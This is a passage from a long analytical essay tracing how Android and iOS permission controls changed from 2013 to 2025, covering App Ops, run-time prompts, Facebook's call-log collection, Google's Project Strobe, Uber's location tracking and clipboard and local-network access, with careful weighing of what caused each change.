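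Readers then told the EFF that Android 4.4.2 had removed App Ops. The Register's *Google tells EFF* (2013) dates the update to Monday 9 December, four days after the FTC announced the flashlight settlement. Peter Eckersley, who wrote the EFF's follow-up post according to Daring Fireball's *The EFF* (2013), installed the update on a test phone and confirmed that App Ops was gone. Google told the EFF that it had released the feature by accident, and that the feature was experimental and could break some apps.

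Dianne Hackborn, a Google engineer, gave a similar account on Google+, quoted in Pocketables' *Google clears up App Ops confusion* (2013). She wrote that the screen was for development and that Google had never meant to give users "a big bunch of undifferentiated knobs". The hidden screen and the October changes support her account. Google was already moving App Ops out of reach before the FTC's announcement, so the two events probably fell four days apart by coincidence.

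The EFF did not think the risk of broken apps justified the removal. It suggested that when a user denied an older app access to their location or address book, Android could give the app a fake location or an empty address book, while apps written for the next API level could receive an error and handle it. The EFF also pointed out that anyone who wanted to use Brightest Flashlight without sharing their location had to stay on the old version of Android and miss the security fixes in 4.4.2.

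### How the prompts work

Google announced run-time prompts for Android M at its developer conference in late May 2015 and released them that autumn in Android 6.0. Developers still list an app's permissions in the manifest, but users no longer have to accept the list to install the app. The prompts work much like the iPhone's contacts prompt. The main difference is that the iPhone showed its prompt as soon as an app tried to read the data, whereas an Android app has to check whether it has the permission and, if not, ask the system to show the prompt.

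The preview version had eight permission groups, including calendar and camera, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Android M and Privacy*.

Developers choose when to ask, so some apps ask for everything at first launch, which is not much better than a list at installation. However, Google requires a program running in the background to open a visible screen before it requests a permission, because the Android Open Source Project wants to spare users requests "that appear out of context". Up to Android 5.1, phone makers and mobile carriers could ship phones with apps that already held dangerous permissions, without telling the buyer. Since Android 6.0, they have needed an exception like the default dialler's to do this.

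According to the Android Developers Blog (2015), the new model applied when an app targeted API level 23 and ran on Android 6.0 or later. An app with a lower target still listed its permissions at installation, and if the owner later revoked one, requests that needed it failed silently. The EFF had proposed a similar arrangement in December 2013, with harmless failures for old apps and a clear refusal for new ones.

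Developers who preferred the old list could keep it by not raising their app's target level. Google Play did not require recent target levels until 2018, and Android continued to install apps with older target levels until 2023. Facebook relied on the same exemption to use still older Android rules in the call-log affair of 2018.

### A flashlight under the new rules

Android 6.0 also added a function that lets apps switch on the flash without the camera permission. Until then, an app usually had to open the camera to use the flash, and so needed the permission. With the new function, a flashlight app had no reason to request any dangerous permission. If one did, users could now refuse and still use the light.

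For Brightest Flashlight in particular, the prompts and the FTC's order solve different parts of the problem.

| | FTC order | Android 6.0 prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Who must follow it | Goldenshores and Geidl | All apps that target level 23 or higher |
| When the user decides | Immediately before the app first collects or sends the location | Before the app first reads the location, at a moment the developer picks |
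| What the user learns | That the app collects the location, how and why, and who receives it | Which app wants access to the location |
| What enforces a refusal | The threat of a penalty | The operating system, which withholds the data |
| Data collected earlier | Deleted within ten days | Unaffected |

The run-time prompt prevents the false choice, since an app can't read the location while the user is still deciding. But it doesn't mention advertisers, an omission that was both the FTC's other charge and its criticism of the permission list. A user who agreed, assuming the flashlight had a good reason to ask, would know no more about the advertising networks than a user in 2013.

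The old permission list included "Full Internet access," but Android 6.0 treats internet access as a normal permission and does not ask users about it. The EFF had instead wanted a way to cut an app off from the network, and had named flashlights among the apps that don't need internet access.

### Asking once

A month before Google announced the prompts, another study, *Android Permissions Remystified* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2015), presented evidence that asking on first use would not be enough. For a week, 36 people used modified Android phones as their main phones. The phones recorded every time an app accessed something that a permission protects, which came to 27 million requests, or over 100,000 per person per day. About 75 per cent came when the user had no sign that the app was running, and 60 per cent came while the screen was off.

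Most of these requests were harmless, such as checks on whether the phone was online. The researchers therefore focused on the 12 permissions for which Felt and colleagues had recommended run-time prompts in 2012. They counted only the times an app actually obtained location data, text messages or browsing history, or sent a text. This happened 5,111 times per person per day, or 213 times an hour, so a prompt each time would have made the phones unusable. Location made up 4,639 of the total, and in 3,881 cases the app was out of sight.

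At the end of the week, the participants looked at screenshots that their phones had taken at some of these moments, learned what an app had been accessing, and said whether they would have blocked it. They would have blocked 35 per cent of the 423 requests they reviewed, and 30 of the 36 participants would have blocked at least one. In just over half of the refusals, they objected because the app did not seem to need the data for its job. "I don't know why my alarm clock needs to know where I am," one participant said.

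Wijesekera and colleagues concluded that the iPhone's method of asking only at the first request was inappropriate. A user might reasonably agree to share their location while looking at a map, but the app could then keep reading it with the phone in their pocket. The researchers suggested software that learns when a user is likely to object and asks only then. Google chose the iPhone's method in Android 6.0, so once a user agreed to share their location with a flashlight app, the app could read it every time it ran.

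The 35 per cent is probably higher than the share people would refuse in everyday use, because blocking a request in the interview had no consequences, whereas refusing one on a real phone may stop a feature from working. The group was also small, and the researchers recruited it through a local advertisement for one mobile network's customers. The counts of what apps did are firmer evidence, because they do not depend on anyone's opinion.

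### Why Google changed its mind

Google had long defended listing permissions at installation by arguing that frequent prompts teach people to press "OK" without reading. In 2015 it justified the new run-time prompts by their timing. Product manager Ben Poiesz explained them at the developer conference, and Gizmodo summed up the change as "Asking at the Right Time". The Android Developers Blog told developers that they could now control when and in what context they asked for permissions. The Android Open Source Project describes the aim as making permissions "more understandable, useful, and secure for users", and cites no incident or study.

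The flashlight case could have been a cause of the move to run-time prompts, since the FTC announced it nearly 18 months before Google committed to them. But the timing is the only evidence of a connection. Google's first Android update after the announcement even removed the only screen where a user could have turned off the flashlight app's access to location.

Research is a more plausible cause of the change. The Berkeley studies, published in 2012, criticised the same feature that Google later dropped, a list of permissions shown before users knew what the app would do with each one. Android 6.0 also follows the 2012 proposal in part, by granting low-risk permissions without a prompt and saving prompts for the serious ones. Mello (2015), in *Google's Android Permissions Get Granular*, wrote that Google "appears to be heeding warnings of security experts", though this was a reporter's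 impression. Google's research website lists *Android Permissions*, so the company knew of the paper at some point, but this does not show that the Android team acted on it. The paper had also advised against letting users decide about permissions individually, which Google later allowed. This evidence, too, shows only the order of events, not that one caused the other. The field study by Wijesekera and colleagues appeared too late to have influenced the decision.

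Competition is a third possibility. By 2013, iPhone apps had needed users' permission to access contacts and photos for over a year, and the EFF judged the iPhone's privacy options "miles ahead of Android's". (The EFF also credited privacy scandals with the iPhone's location prompt, the same mistake MacRumors made.) CyanogenMod, an unofficial version of Android, already had its own "Privacy Guard". Google could have noticed without a scandal that rivals and Android hobbyists were offering privacy controls its users lacked.

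In June 2015 Hiroshi Lockheimer, Google's head of engineering for Android and Chrome, discussed in an interview why the change had taken so long, starting with the release and withdrawal of App Ops, according to Android Authority's *Android head explains reasoning behind new permission system* (2015). Google's engineers had been able to switch off single permissions since at least July 2013, before the FTC announced its case, but Google's stated worry was that apps would break. The 2015 prompts avoided this by applying only to apps whose developers had opted in with a new target level. Google therefore probably waited more because of old apps than because it lacked evidence that the list was failing.

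## 2018 to 2020: call logs and text messages

Google's choice to let older apps keep older rules caused a problem that surfaced in March 2018, when Facebook users found that the company had records of years of their phone calls. Within seven months, Google had given call logs their own permission group and announced that most apps in its store could no longer request access to them. The Facebook discovery may not have prompted these changes, since Google says it began the review behind them at the start of 2018, before anyone had written about Facebook's call logs.

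### What users found in their archives

Dylan McKay, a Facebook user in New Zealand, downloaded the data that the company held on him. On 21 March 2018 he wrote on Twitter that it somehow included "my entire call history with my partner's mum". The data covered about two years of calls from his Android phone, with names, numbers and the length of each call.

Many people were looking through their archives that week because the press had just reported that Cambridge Analytica, an elections firm, had collected Facebook users' data without authorisation. Some users were downloading their data before deleting their accounts. Morris (2018), in *Facebook Harvested Detailed Call and SMS Logs For Years, Report Says*, reported that Facebook's share price fell nearly 14 per cent in the nine days after the story broke.

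Sean Gallagher (2018) described similar archives from several other users and from his own account in *Facebook scraped call, text message data for years from Android phones*, an article for the news site Ars Technica. His archive contained records of calls from a phone he had used in 2015 and 2016, and records of text and picture messages.

The archives contained only metadata, not the content of calls or messages. The EFF argued that this did not make the collection minor, because whom someone calls, and when, can reveal a great deal about their habits and social circle.

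iPhone users had no such records in their archives, because Apple has never let other companies' apps read the call log. Apple had therefore closed this resource before any scandal, which counts against the idea that platforms only ever tighten access after harm. The price was that iPhone owners could not have some of the call-related apps that Android users had.

### Facebook's denial

Facebook's *Fact Check* (2018), published on 25 March, denied that the company had logged anyone's calls without permission. Facebook said that logging was an optional feature of its chat app, Messenger, and of Facebook Lite, a lightweight version of its main app, and that users had to "expressly agree" to it. Messenger had offered the feature since 2015. The company also said that it did not sell the data, and that it deleted users' call and text history if they turned the feature off.

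The strongest evidence against this account is Gallagher's archive. His Google Play records confirmed that he had never installed Messenger on his Android devices. He had installed the main Facebook app on a tablet and on the phone whose calls appeared in the archive. The calls ran from the end of 2015 to late 2016, when he erased the phone and reinstalled its operating system. The end date suggests that an app on the phone had been sending the records, but according to Facebook, the main app did not have that feature.

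The Guardian's *Facebook logged SMS texts and phone calls without explicitly notifying users* (2018) challenged the claim that users had agreed to the logging. In at least one earlier version of Messenger, Facebook told users only that they would be able to "send and receive SMS in Messenger", and did not mention that it would upload and store their message history. The prompt had a large blue "OK" button and a much smaller grey link to the settings. The prompt that Facebook showed in its denial included a mention of continuous uploading, but according to The Guardian it dated only from 2016. When the newspaper asked Facebook whether it stood by its claim, the company referred it back to *Fact Check*.

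McKay's case is weaker evidence because it depends on his memory. He told Gallagher that he had installed Messenger in 2015, removed and reinstalled it several times, and never explicitly let it read his calls and texts. He could have tapped "OK" on a prompt like the one The Guardian described without realising what it allowed.

The Guardian also pointed out that every affected user had accepted an Android permission. The dispute was therefore over whether someone who let an app read their contacts had also agreed to let it collect their call history. Older versions of Android treated the two as the same.

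### Why contacts included the call log

Android had no separate permission for the call log until version 4.1, released in 2012. Until then, any app that could read contacts could also read the call log, and the list of permissions shown at installation did not mention this. Google then created the READ_CALL_LOG permission and had to decide how to treat existing apps, which were written before the permission existed.

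Google solved this by giving older apps the call-log permissions automatically. In *Implement call log permission compatibility*, a code change of 5 April, Dianne Hackborn (2012) wrote that if an app from before Android 4.1 requests contacts, "it will implicitly be given read/write call log". The code checks whether an app's target API level is below 16, the level of Android 4.1. If it is, and the app requests permission to read contacts but not the call log, the code adds permission to read the call log. It does the same for permission to change the call log.

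Apps written for the new version had to request access to the call log separately. This included Google's own test programs, as Muramatsu (2012) recorded a few days later in *Fix ContactsTest and ProviderPermissionTest*.

Google made this split two months after the Path scandal. The two may be connected, since both concerned what an app could learn from the contacts permission, but the only evidence is the timing.

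The exception for old apps had no end date, and developers set the target level of their own apps. A company that wanted call logs along with contacts could simply leave its target level low. According to Gallagher, Facebook exploited the older rules in this way on some devices until October 2017. What the phone's owner saw depended on the version of Android:

- On versions before Android 4.1, the installation list mentioned contacts, and access to the call log came with them.
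- From Android 4.1 to 5.1, the list mentioned both, but the user had to accept everything or go without the app.
- From Android 6.0, run-time prompts let the user share contacts and refuse the call log, but only apps with a target level of 23 or higher showed them.

Gallagher wrote that as many as half of Android users were still on versions older than 6.0 in March 2018, partly because mobile carriers restricted updates.

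Gallagher and The Guardian are probably wrong that permission to read contacts also gave access to text-message logs. Google's compatibility rule covers only the call log, and Android had a separate permission for reading text messages. Facebook would have needed that permission too, although before Android 6.0 users accepted both permissions in the same list.

### The emails of 2015

On 5 December 2018 a committee of the British Parliament published about 250 pages of internal Facebook documents. They came from a lawsuit by Six4Three, an app developer that had lost access to data about its users' friends. According to TechTarget, the documents showed that Facebook's privacy and legal teams had been studying the risks of permissions to read call logs and text messages as early as November 2013.

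In February 2015, Facebook's growth team wanted the company's Android app to collect call logs, partly to improve friend suggestions. A product manager, Michael LeBeau, wrote that this was "a pretty high-risk thing to do from a PR perspective" but that the team would probably go ahead. He expected Android to show users a permission dialog when they upgraded, and said such dialogs "tank upgrade rates". He also feared a screenshot of the "scary Android permissions screen" would spread online, as had happened before, according to Gizmodo.

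Yul Kwon, then Facebook's deputy chief privacy officer, later reported that the growth team's first tests suggested it could upgrade users "without subjecting them to an Android permissions dialog at all", according to The Intercept's *Here’s Facebook’s Former “Privacy Sherpa” Discussing How to Harm Your Facebook Privacy* (2018). Users would still have to click to upgrade. Kwon also indicated that the team had dropped its plan to collect text messages.

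Facebook's *Response to Six4Three Documents* (2018) said Six4Three had cherrypicked the documents. It described the exchange as a discussion of how Facebook's own opt-in would interact with Android's permission screens, and "not a discussion about avoiding asking people for permission".

This defence is compatible with the emails, because LeBeau had also mentioned an opt-in notice inside the app. According to The Next Web (2018), the committee wrote in its published summary that Facebook had planned to make it as hard as possible for users to know about the feature. That goes further than the messages quoted here. The Intercept found it unclear whether Kwon's remark about skipping a dialog also applied to the in-app notice, or how the discussion ended.

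The emails do show that staff wanted to avoid Android's permission dialog, whose timing and wording Facebook did not control. Facebook wrote the notice in its own app, and it did not state in the early Messenger prompt that it would upload people's message history. The exchange took place months before Android 6.0, when an app could get a dangerous permission through an installation or upgrade without requesting it separately.

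### Project Strobe

Project Strobe was Google's review of outside developers' access to its users' data. The earliest trace of it in Android is a code change by Hackborn, *Fix issue #78230210*, subtitled "Strobe: Need separate runtime permission group for READ_CALL_LOG and WRITE_CALL_LOG". The e Foundation, which makes its own version of Android, keeps a copy of the change, and its *Merge "Fix issue #78230210* places the change in the code branch for Android P, which became Android 9.

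Neither record has a date, but other records narrow down the timing. Google had finished the change by 6 June 2018, when it released a test version of Android that contained the new group. Google appears to number issues in ascending order, and *Check for WRITE_CALL_LOG permission in CallLogNotificationsQueryHelper* (zachh, 2018) dealt with issues 79667976 and 79925108 on 21 May, so someone at Google probably opened the lower-numbered issue 78230210 before then.

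Google's issue numbers give a rough date for the Strobe issue. They rose by an average of about 33,000 a day in the six years after Muramatsu's change of April 2012, which concerned issue 6309293. At that rate, the Strobe issue would date from around the end of March 2018, or from April or May if the numbers were rising faster by 2018. This estimate could easily be wrong by several weeks, so it cannot show whether the issue came before or after the call-log story, which broke between 21 and 25 March.

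#### The new permission group

Android 6.0 had put the call log in the "phone" group, along with permissions to make calls and read the phone's status. An app that wanted to read the call log therefore triggered a general request for access to phone features. XDA Developers' *New permission group in Android P makes it clear when apps want* called the wording of this request "extremely vague".

Hackborn's change moved three permissions into a new group called CALL_LOG. Two let apps read and change the call log, and the third lets an app see the number the user is dialling and redirect or stop the call. The new group has its own prompt, to let an app "access your phone call logs", so users can now let an app make calls without giving it their call history. Google said the group gave users better control over apps that needed sensitive information about calls, as Android Police reported on 6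 June.

The new group alone would have been easy to get around. Apps that could read the phone's status also received the number for each incoming and outgoing call, so they could have built their own call logs. Gunn's *Require READ_CALL_LOG permission to see phone numbers in phone state* closed this gap by withholding the number from any app without the call-log permission.

The call-log group first appeared in the third test version of Android 9, in which Google also finalised the programming interfaces, so Google had added the group late in development.

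#### The store rule

On 8 October 2018 Google announced the first results of the review. Ben Smith, a Google vice-president, wrote in *Project Strobe* (2018) that people who grant access to text messages, contacts and phone data "do so with certain use cases in mind". Google Play would therefore allow only the user's default app for calls or messages to request call logs and text messages, with a few exceptions such as voicemail and backup apps.

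The contacts permission still gave apps some information about whom the user had recently been in touch with, so that a messaging app could show recent contacts, for example. Smith said that Google would remove this information from the permission within months. The review limited access to Gmail on similar grounds, allowing only apps that directly improved the use of e-mail.

Paul Bankhead (2018), a product manager at Google Play, told developers that enforcement would begin after 90 days, which meant early January 2019. He also suggested ways for apps to work without the permissions. For example, an app that confirms a user's phone number by sending a code could use an interface that gives it access to only that message. To send a text, an app could open the user's messaging app with the text already filled in.

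Developers who wanted to keep the permissions had to submit a declaration form explaining why. Bankhead (2019), in *Reminder SMS/Call Log Policy Changes*, a post of 14 January, listed what reviewers considered:

1. whether ordinary users would see why such an app has to have all of the data;
2. how much the feature benefits the user;
3. how important the permission is to the app's core function;
4. what risks would arise if all apps with the same use had access;
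5. whether a narrower alternative exists.

Under the fourth criterion, an honest developer can lose the permission because of what others might do with it. A run-time prompt cannot account for that risk, because one person is deciding about one app.

Bankhead wrote that Google would spend the next few weeks removing apps whose developers had neither dropped the permissions nor submitted a form. Developers who had submitted the form had until 9 March to comply. By then tens of thousands of developers had changed their apps or submitted the form. Google said it applied the same criteria to dozens of its own apps.

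#### Hard restriction in Android 10

The store rule did not change Android itself, so Android 9 still let apps installed from outside Google Play ask for call logs. Android 10, released in 2019, narrowed that route by making the call log and text message permissions hard-restricted, which limits them to apps on an allowlist. Google Play can leave an app off the list when it installs it, and the operating system then enforces that decision. According to the Android Open Source Project, apps that come preinstalled or hold certain roles on the phone are added to the list automatically.

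The route to the call log narrowed at each step:

| Change | How an app could get the call log afterwards |
|---|---|
| Android 4.1, 2012 | By listing READ_CALL_LOG, or automatically with contacts if its target level was below 16 |
| Android 6.0, 2015 | Through the general prompt for phone features, if its target level was 23 or higher |
| Android 9, 2018 | Through a prompt about call logs |
| Google Play's rule, 2019 | Through the same prompt, but only as the default phone app or with Google's approval |
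| Android 10, 2019 | Through the same prompt, but only if the app was on the allowlist |

By 2020, most apps could not obtain the call log even if the user wanted to share it, but READ_CALL_LOG had kept the protection level "dangerous" throughout. Hackborn's change shows the same label before and after the move to the new group. Comparing only the protection levels of 2012 and 2020 would therefore miss the restriction.

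### Testing the cause

Smith wrote that Google had started Project Strobe "at the beginning of this year". If so, the review began before the stories about Facebook's call logs and Cambridge Analytica broke in the second half of March, and neither can have prompted it. Smith did not mention Facebook in his announcement, so he did not cite the call-log story as a cause.

However, Strobe covered Google accounts, Gmail and the social network Google+ as well as Android, so Google could have begun the review in January without planning any change to call log permissions. The earliest evidence of a specific commitment is the code change, which Google completed at most 11 weeks after McKay's post. Google added the group late in the release cycle, and it covered one of the kinds of data that Facebook had collected. These facts make the Facebook story an indicated cause of the new group, but only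 just, because the code change has "Strobe" in its title, which ties it to a review that Google says was already under way.

Google's account also needs some caution, because the company had a strong reason to say that it had been examining its own practices since January. Smith's post disclosed a flaw in Google+ that had let apps read profile details, such as e-mail addresses, occupations and ages, which users had shared with friends but not made public. Google had found and fixed the flaw in March and had not told anyone outside the company. It announced the flaw after the Wall Street Journal had reported it, according to Android Authority's *Google+ to shut down after private user data exposed* (2018).

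The Journal's report probably affected the timing of Google's announcement of the store rule more than the rule's content. Google had already built the new permission group, and a policy with exceptions, forms and technical alternatives takes longer than a day to write.

The Cambridge Analytica scandal may have led both to the call-log story and to Google's stricter rules. Its link to the call-log story is fairly clear, because Gallagher wrote that the users he spoke to had checked their archives only after the scandal broke. Without it, the records might have gone unnoticed for longer.

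The link to Google's rules is less certain. 9to5Google's *Google announces Project Strobe to limit third-party access to user data* (2018) presented Strobe against the background of the scandal, but that is a journalist's framing. The Google+ flaw is a better reason to suspect a connection, because it gave apps data about a user's friends, as the Facebook platform that Cambridge Analytica exploited had done. The flaw may have involved up to 500,000 accounts and 438 apps.

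Press accounts, including AppleInsider's, said that Google kept quiet to avoid regulatory scrutiny. Smith wrote instead that Google's privacy office had considered whether it could identify the affected users, whether there was evidence of misuse, and whether users or developers could do anything in response, and that the flaw met none of the thresholds for notifying people. Google had kept the relevant logs for only two weeks, so it could not confirm who had been affected.

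If the press accounts are right, Google was worried in March 2018 about being drawn into the same kind of trouble as Facebook. That would have given it a strong motive to restrict call logs and other easily abused data before a journalist found another case of abuse. But the accounts explain why Google hid a flaw in Google+, and none of them connects that decision to the Android permission change, so they are only indirect evidence of why Google made the change.

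The new rules were also poorly suited to stopping the practice that had caused the outrage. The CALL_LOG prompt does not stop an app that targets an API level below 23 from receiving its permissions at installation. Google Play addressed that directly with a separate requirement, which Bankhead described as already announced, that updates target Android 8.0 or higher from 1 November 2018. If Gallagher's date is right, Facebook had also stopped relying on the older rules five months before McKay opened his archive. This evidence fits a general review of what apps could access better than a response to Facebook in particular.

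Google had already separated access to call logs from access to contacts in 2012, before the Facebook story. But it made an exception for old apps, so for years their access to contacts still included call logs. Concern for old apps had also delayed run-time prompts.

### Tasker and the call recorders

The store rule affected many apps that nobody had accused of misusing data. XDA Developers' *Google’s restrictions on SMS/Call Log permissions are forcing some apps to abandon* described several that Google refused in the first months. One was Tasker, a popular paid app that automates tasks on a phone, such as running an action when a particular text message arrives. Others were ACR Call Recorder and the paid version of EasyJoin, an app for sending texts and managing calls from another device.

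The main difficulty was Google's "core functionality" test, which allowed an app to have the permissions only for its main purpose, the feature without which users would consider it broken. EasyJoin did many things, so reviewers judged that it did not need call and text permissions for its core function. Tasker's purpose was to automate almost anything, and reviewers decided that its automation of calls and messages was not eligible. XDA Developers noted that developers might have to move such features into a separate app, where they would become the core function, and that Google might still reject that app.

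Google's first list of exceptions included caller ID and spam blocking, companion apps for connected devices, syncing messages between devices, and financial services that work by text message. After complaints, it added task automation. Bankhead confirmed that Google had extended the list after feedback from developers. Tasker's developer announced on 4 January 2019 that Google had approved the app, so it lost no features. His other app, Join, was still under review.

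XDA Developers accepted that inattentive users needed protection, but asked whether that should come "at the cost of the informed and consenting user". This is a fair objection to store approval in general. Android 6.0's run-time prompts let a Tasker user who understood the risk accept it. Under the store rule, that user's agreement was not enough unless Google had already approved the app, and Android 10 gave users no way to add an app to the allowlist themselves.

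People may accept a prompt without thinking, as many did when they let Facebook read their contacts, while under the store rule reviewers may refuse an app that its users have considered carefully. Google's exceptions made such refusals less common, but only for the types of app whose developers had complained successfully.

### A 98 per cent drop

In May 2019, *Update on Project Strobe* (Smith, 2019) reported that the number of apps with access to call logs and text messages had fallen by more than 98 per cent. The following February, *How we fought bad apps and malicious developers in 2019* (Ahn, 2020) repeated the 98 per cent figure and added that the remaining 2 per cent needed the data for their core function.

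None of the earlier changes to Android's treatment of call logs has a comparable figure. If the figure is even roughly right, requiring store approval reduced the number of apps with access far more than another prompt probably would have. Prompts leave the decision to users, and an app can keep asking new users indefinitely, whereas the store rule made developers justify the permission or give it up.

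But the figure is Google's own, and neither post gives the number of apps before and after, so nobody outside the company can check it. It also counts an app with a few hundred users the same as one with a billion. If the apps that kept access were mostly the popular ones, the share of people whose call logs some company could read may have fallen much less. The figure also combines developers who found a less intrusive method, those who removed a feature, and those whose apps Google took down. Smith wrote that the affected apps could still deliver their core services, some by "eliminating minor functionality", but the developers of EasyJoin and ACR Call Recorder would probably not have called the features they stood to lose minor.

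The drop also does not measure how much misuse the rule prevented. Google did not report how many of the apps had been collecting call logs for purposes users did not expect. The remaining 2 per cent had met Google's criteria for needing the data, but those criteria do not limit what a company does with it afterwards. Messenger could still qualify for access to text messages if a user made it the default messaging app, as its early "send and receive SMS" prompt had invited people to do.

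## 2016 to 2026: background location, the clipboard and the local network

Google could close the call log to most apps because most apps work without it. Location, the clipboard and the home network are harder to close off because ordinary apps use them to draw a map, paste an address or play a video on the television. Since 2016 Apple and Google have therefore mostly limited when and how apps can use them. Each resource also had its own scandal, but the timing of the scandal relative to the new limits varied.

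### Uber removes an option

Since iOS 8, released in 2014, the iPhone has had separate permissions for apps to read its location at any time and only while in use. At first, developers decided which options users saw. Uber offered "while using" until November 2016, when an app update left riders with only "Always" and "Never", according to Fortune's *Uber Ditches Tracking Feature After Concern Over Customer Privacy* (2017).

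Uber wanted to collect a rider's location from the moment they requested a car until five minutes after the trip ended, even with the app in the background. In a statement quoted by Tripwire, a security company, Uber said this would improve pickups, drop-offs, customer service and safety. KPBS (2016), a public broadcaster, pointed out that Uber could now see where riders went after leaving the car. Uber promised the five-minute limit, but iOS did not enforce it. A rider who chose "Always" had given the app permission to read their location at any time.

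Uber had hinted at the change in June 2015, about 17 months before the update, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, had complained to the FTC about it. After the update, the group said that "the FTC failed to act and Uber is now tracking users non-stop", Lifehacker Australia reported.

In June 2017 Apple announced that in iOS 11 an app that asked for "Always" would also have to offer "while using". Uber agreed to restore the "while using" option on 29 August, three weeks before Apple released iOS 11. Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, told Fortune that he and a team of about 500 had been working on customer privacy since he joined in 2015. But iOS 11 would have given iPhone users the option back anyway. Uber also said it might still collect any rider's location in the background in cases such as fraud and safety incidents, according to the Los Angeles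 Times' *Uber says it’ll stop tracking riders after they’re dropped off* (2017).

Apple announced the new rule seven months after Uber's update, and it banned what Uber had done, which was to offer users only "Always" or "Never". This suggests that Uber's update was a cause of the rule, but Apple did not name Uber, and other apps had also been offering only those two options.

Android users gained much less from the affair. Uber promised the third option only for iPhones, because Android had no "while using" setting. For two more years, Android owners who disliked the tracking could only switch off Uber's access to location altogether.

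### A million phones in New York

On 10 December 2018 the New York Times published an investigation of companies that collect location data from ordinary apps. Its reporters had obtained a sample held by one such company, with more than 235 million positions from over 1.2 million phones in the New York area, gathered during three days in 2017. The average was about 65 positions per phone per day, but the company recorded some phones more than 14,000 times a day.

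The data contained no names, but the positions were accurate to within a few yards, and a phone that spends every night at one house and every day at one school is easy to match to a person. The reporters identified a maths teacher this way and, with her agreement, examined her records. The company had logged her location more than 8,600 times over about four months.

At least 75 companies were receiving precise locations from apps whose users had turned on location for services such as local news or weather. The reporters also tested 20 apps and found that 17 sent exact coordinates, to about 70 businesses in total. Most of these users had agreed to a location prompt, but as with Brightest Flashlight, the prompt did not identify who would receive the data.

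Google released Android 10 in September 2019 with a separate permission for reading location in the background. Users could now allow an app to read their location all the time, allow it only while they were using the app, or refuse. Google had shown the change to developers in the first public test version in March, three months after the investigation, so it looks like a response.

The investigation probably did not prompt Android 10's option to limit an app's location access to the time it is in use. In January 2019, about five weeks after the investigation appeared, XDA Developers described a leaked build of Android 10 that already had the option. Google is unlikely to have designed and built a change to Android's permission system in five weeks that included Christmas. It had also started limiting background location before the investigation. Android 8.0, released in 2017, let apps in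 the background get a new position only a few times per hour, which Google said was to save power.

The only evidence that the investigation led to the new permission is therefore that the investigation came first. Google already had better reasons to act. The iPhone had offered the choice since 2014, and in 2015 Wijesekera and colleagues had counted thousands of location readings per person per day by apps the user could not see.

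### One-time access and the store rule

Apple added an "Allow Once" option in iOS 13, also released in 2019, and Google followed a year later with "Only this time" in Android 11. Google's option covers only location, the microphone and the camera, according to Android Developers. Android 11 also stops showing an app's prompt after the user has denied the permission more than once. Earlier versions let the app keep asking unless the user had ticked "don't ask again".

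Android 11 also made background location harder for apps to get. If an app targets Android 11, its permission prompt no longer includes the option to allow location all the time, so the user has to choose it in the settings.

In February 2020 Google announced that apps on Google Play would need its approval to read location in the background, under a procedure like the one for call logs. It said many apps requesting this access did not need it, and that Android 10 users who had the choice picked "while using" the app more than half the time. The rule was due to cover new apps from August 2020 and existing ones from November, but Google later extended the deadline for existing apps into 2021.

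Google cited its own review of apps, not the New York Times investigation published 14 months earlier. One-time access and the store rule both came after the investigation, but the timing is the only evidence that it led to them.

### The clipboard

The clipboard holds whatever the user last copied, which may be a password. When Michael Tsai complained in 2010 that any iPhone app could read his address book, he mentioned the clipboard too. Two years later, Apple began requiring apps to ask before reading contacts, but they still had unrestricted access to the clipboard in iOS 13.3, according to MacRumors' *Popular iPhone and iPad Apps Reportedly 'Snooping' on Pasteboard Data* (2020).

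On 10 March 2020 the developers Talal Haj Bakry and Tommy Mysk published *Popular iPhone and iPad Apps Snooping on the Pasteboard* (2020), a list of popular apps that read the clipboard without being asked. They connected an iPhone to a computer running Xcode, Apple's software for developers, and searched the phone's log, which records every use of the clipboard, for apps that read its text when the user had not pasted anything. They found dozens, including TikTok, the game 8 Ball Pool and Hotels.com. Many read the clipboard every time the user opened them.

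The log recorded that an app had read the text but not what the app did with it. Mysk and Haj Bakry also demonstrated that an iPhone app could read something the user had copied on a Mac, because Apple's devices can share a clipboard when they are near each other.

They had already reported a related weakness to Apple in January that let an app learn where the user had been from a copied photo. By their account, Apple replied that it did not see a problem.

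On 22 June 2020 Apple released the first developer test version of iOS 14, which displayed a banner whenever an app read something the user had copied in another app. Testers saw the banner repeatedly, and a video of it drew more than 87,000 views in under a week, according to Schneier on Security's *iPhone Apps Stealing Clipboard Data* (2020). TikTok had promised in March to stop reading the clipboard, but the test version showed that it still did. TechRadar's *It's not just TikTok* counted another 53 apps that read the clipboard. TikTok said a spam-detection feature was the cause and removed it.

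People learned about TikTok's behaviour from Apple's banner, so the June headlines cannot have led Apple to add it. This reverses the usual order, in which a scandal leads to a control. The March report could have influenced Apple, because it appeared 15 weeks before the test version. That would have been enough time to add a banner, which is a small feature triggered by events the phone was already logging. The timing is only weak evidence that the report was a cause, because Apple may well have been planning the banner already.

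The banner told users after an app had read the clipboard and did not restrict what the app could read, so it does not count as a reclassification. But developers did not want users to see the banner. Mysk and Haj Bakry retested the apps on their list on 30 June and again on 16 August, and crossed out the ones that had stopped reading the clipboard.

Some of that improvement came before the banner. Hugo Tunius' *Snooping on the Clipboard Snoopers* (2020), an iOS developer's review of most of the accused apps, came out in early June, before anyone outside Apple had the test version of iOS 14. By then some apps had already removed the code, though many had not. Tunius also doubted the general assumption that the apps were spying. An app can have an innocent reason to look at the clipboard, such as offering to open a link the user has just copied. iOS 14 supports this by letting an app check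 whether the clipboard probably contains a link, without reading the text.

Apple did not restrict clipboard access until iOS 16, released in September 2022. Since then, iOS has shown a prompt when an app tries to read text copied in another app, unless the user has tapped "Paste". The prompt appeared too often at first, and Apple fixed this within weeks. It then added a setting for each app that lets users allow or refuse pasting permanently. The TikTok story came more than two years before the prompt, and the only link between them is that the story came first.

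Google had already restricted clipboard access in 2019 with Android 10, which lets an app read the clipboard only while the user has the app open or if it is the phone's default keyboard. That restriction would not have stopped TikTok from reading the clipboard whenever the user opened the app. In 2021, Android 12 added a notice like Apple's.

### The local network

The local network consists of the devices connected to the same router, such as a printer, a television and a speaker. The combination of devices in a home is distinctive, so an app that can see them may recognise the household and work out where the phone is, even if the user has refused to share their location. Apple added a prompt for local network access in the same version of iOS as the clipboard banner, though there had been no scandal comparable to Path's.

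Android let any app with internet access reach the local network, and it shows no prompt for internet access. Google's *Local network permission* explains that the company is ending this because apps can use the local network to fingerprint users and infer their location. Android 16 included the restriction in early 2025 as a test that developers could switch on for their own apps.

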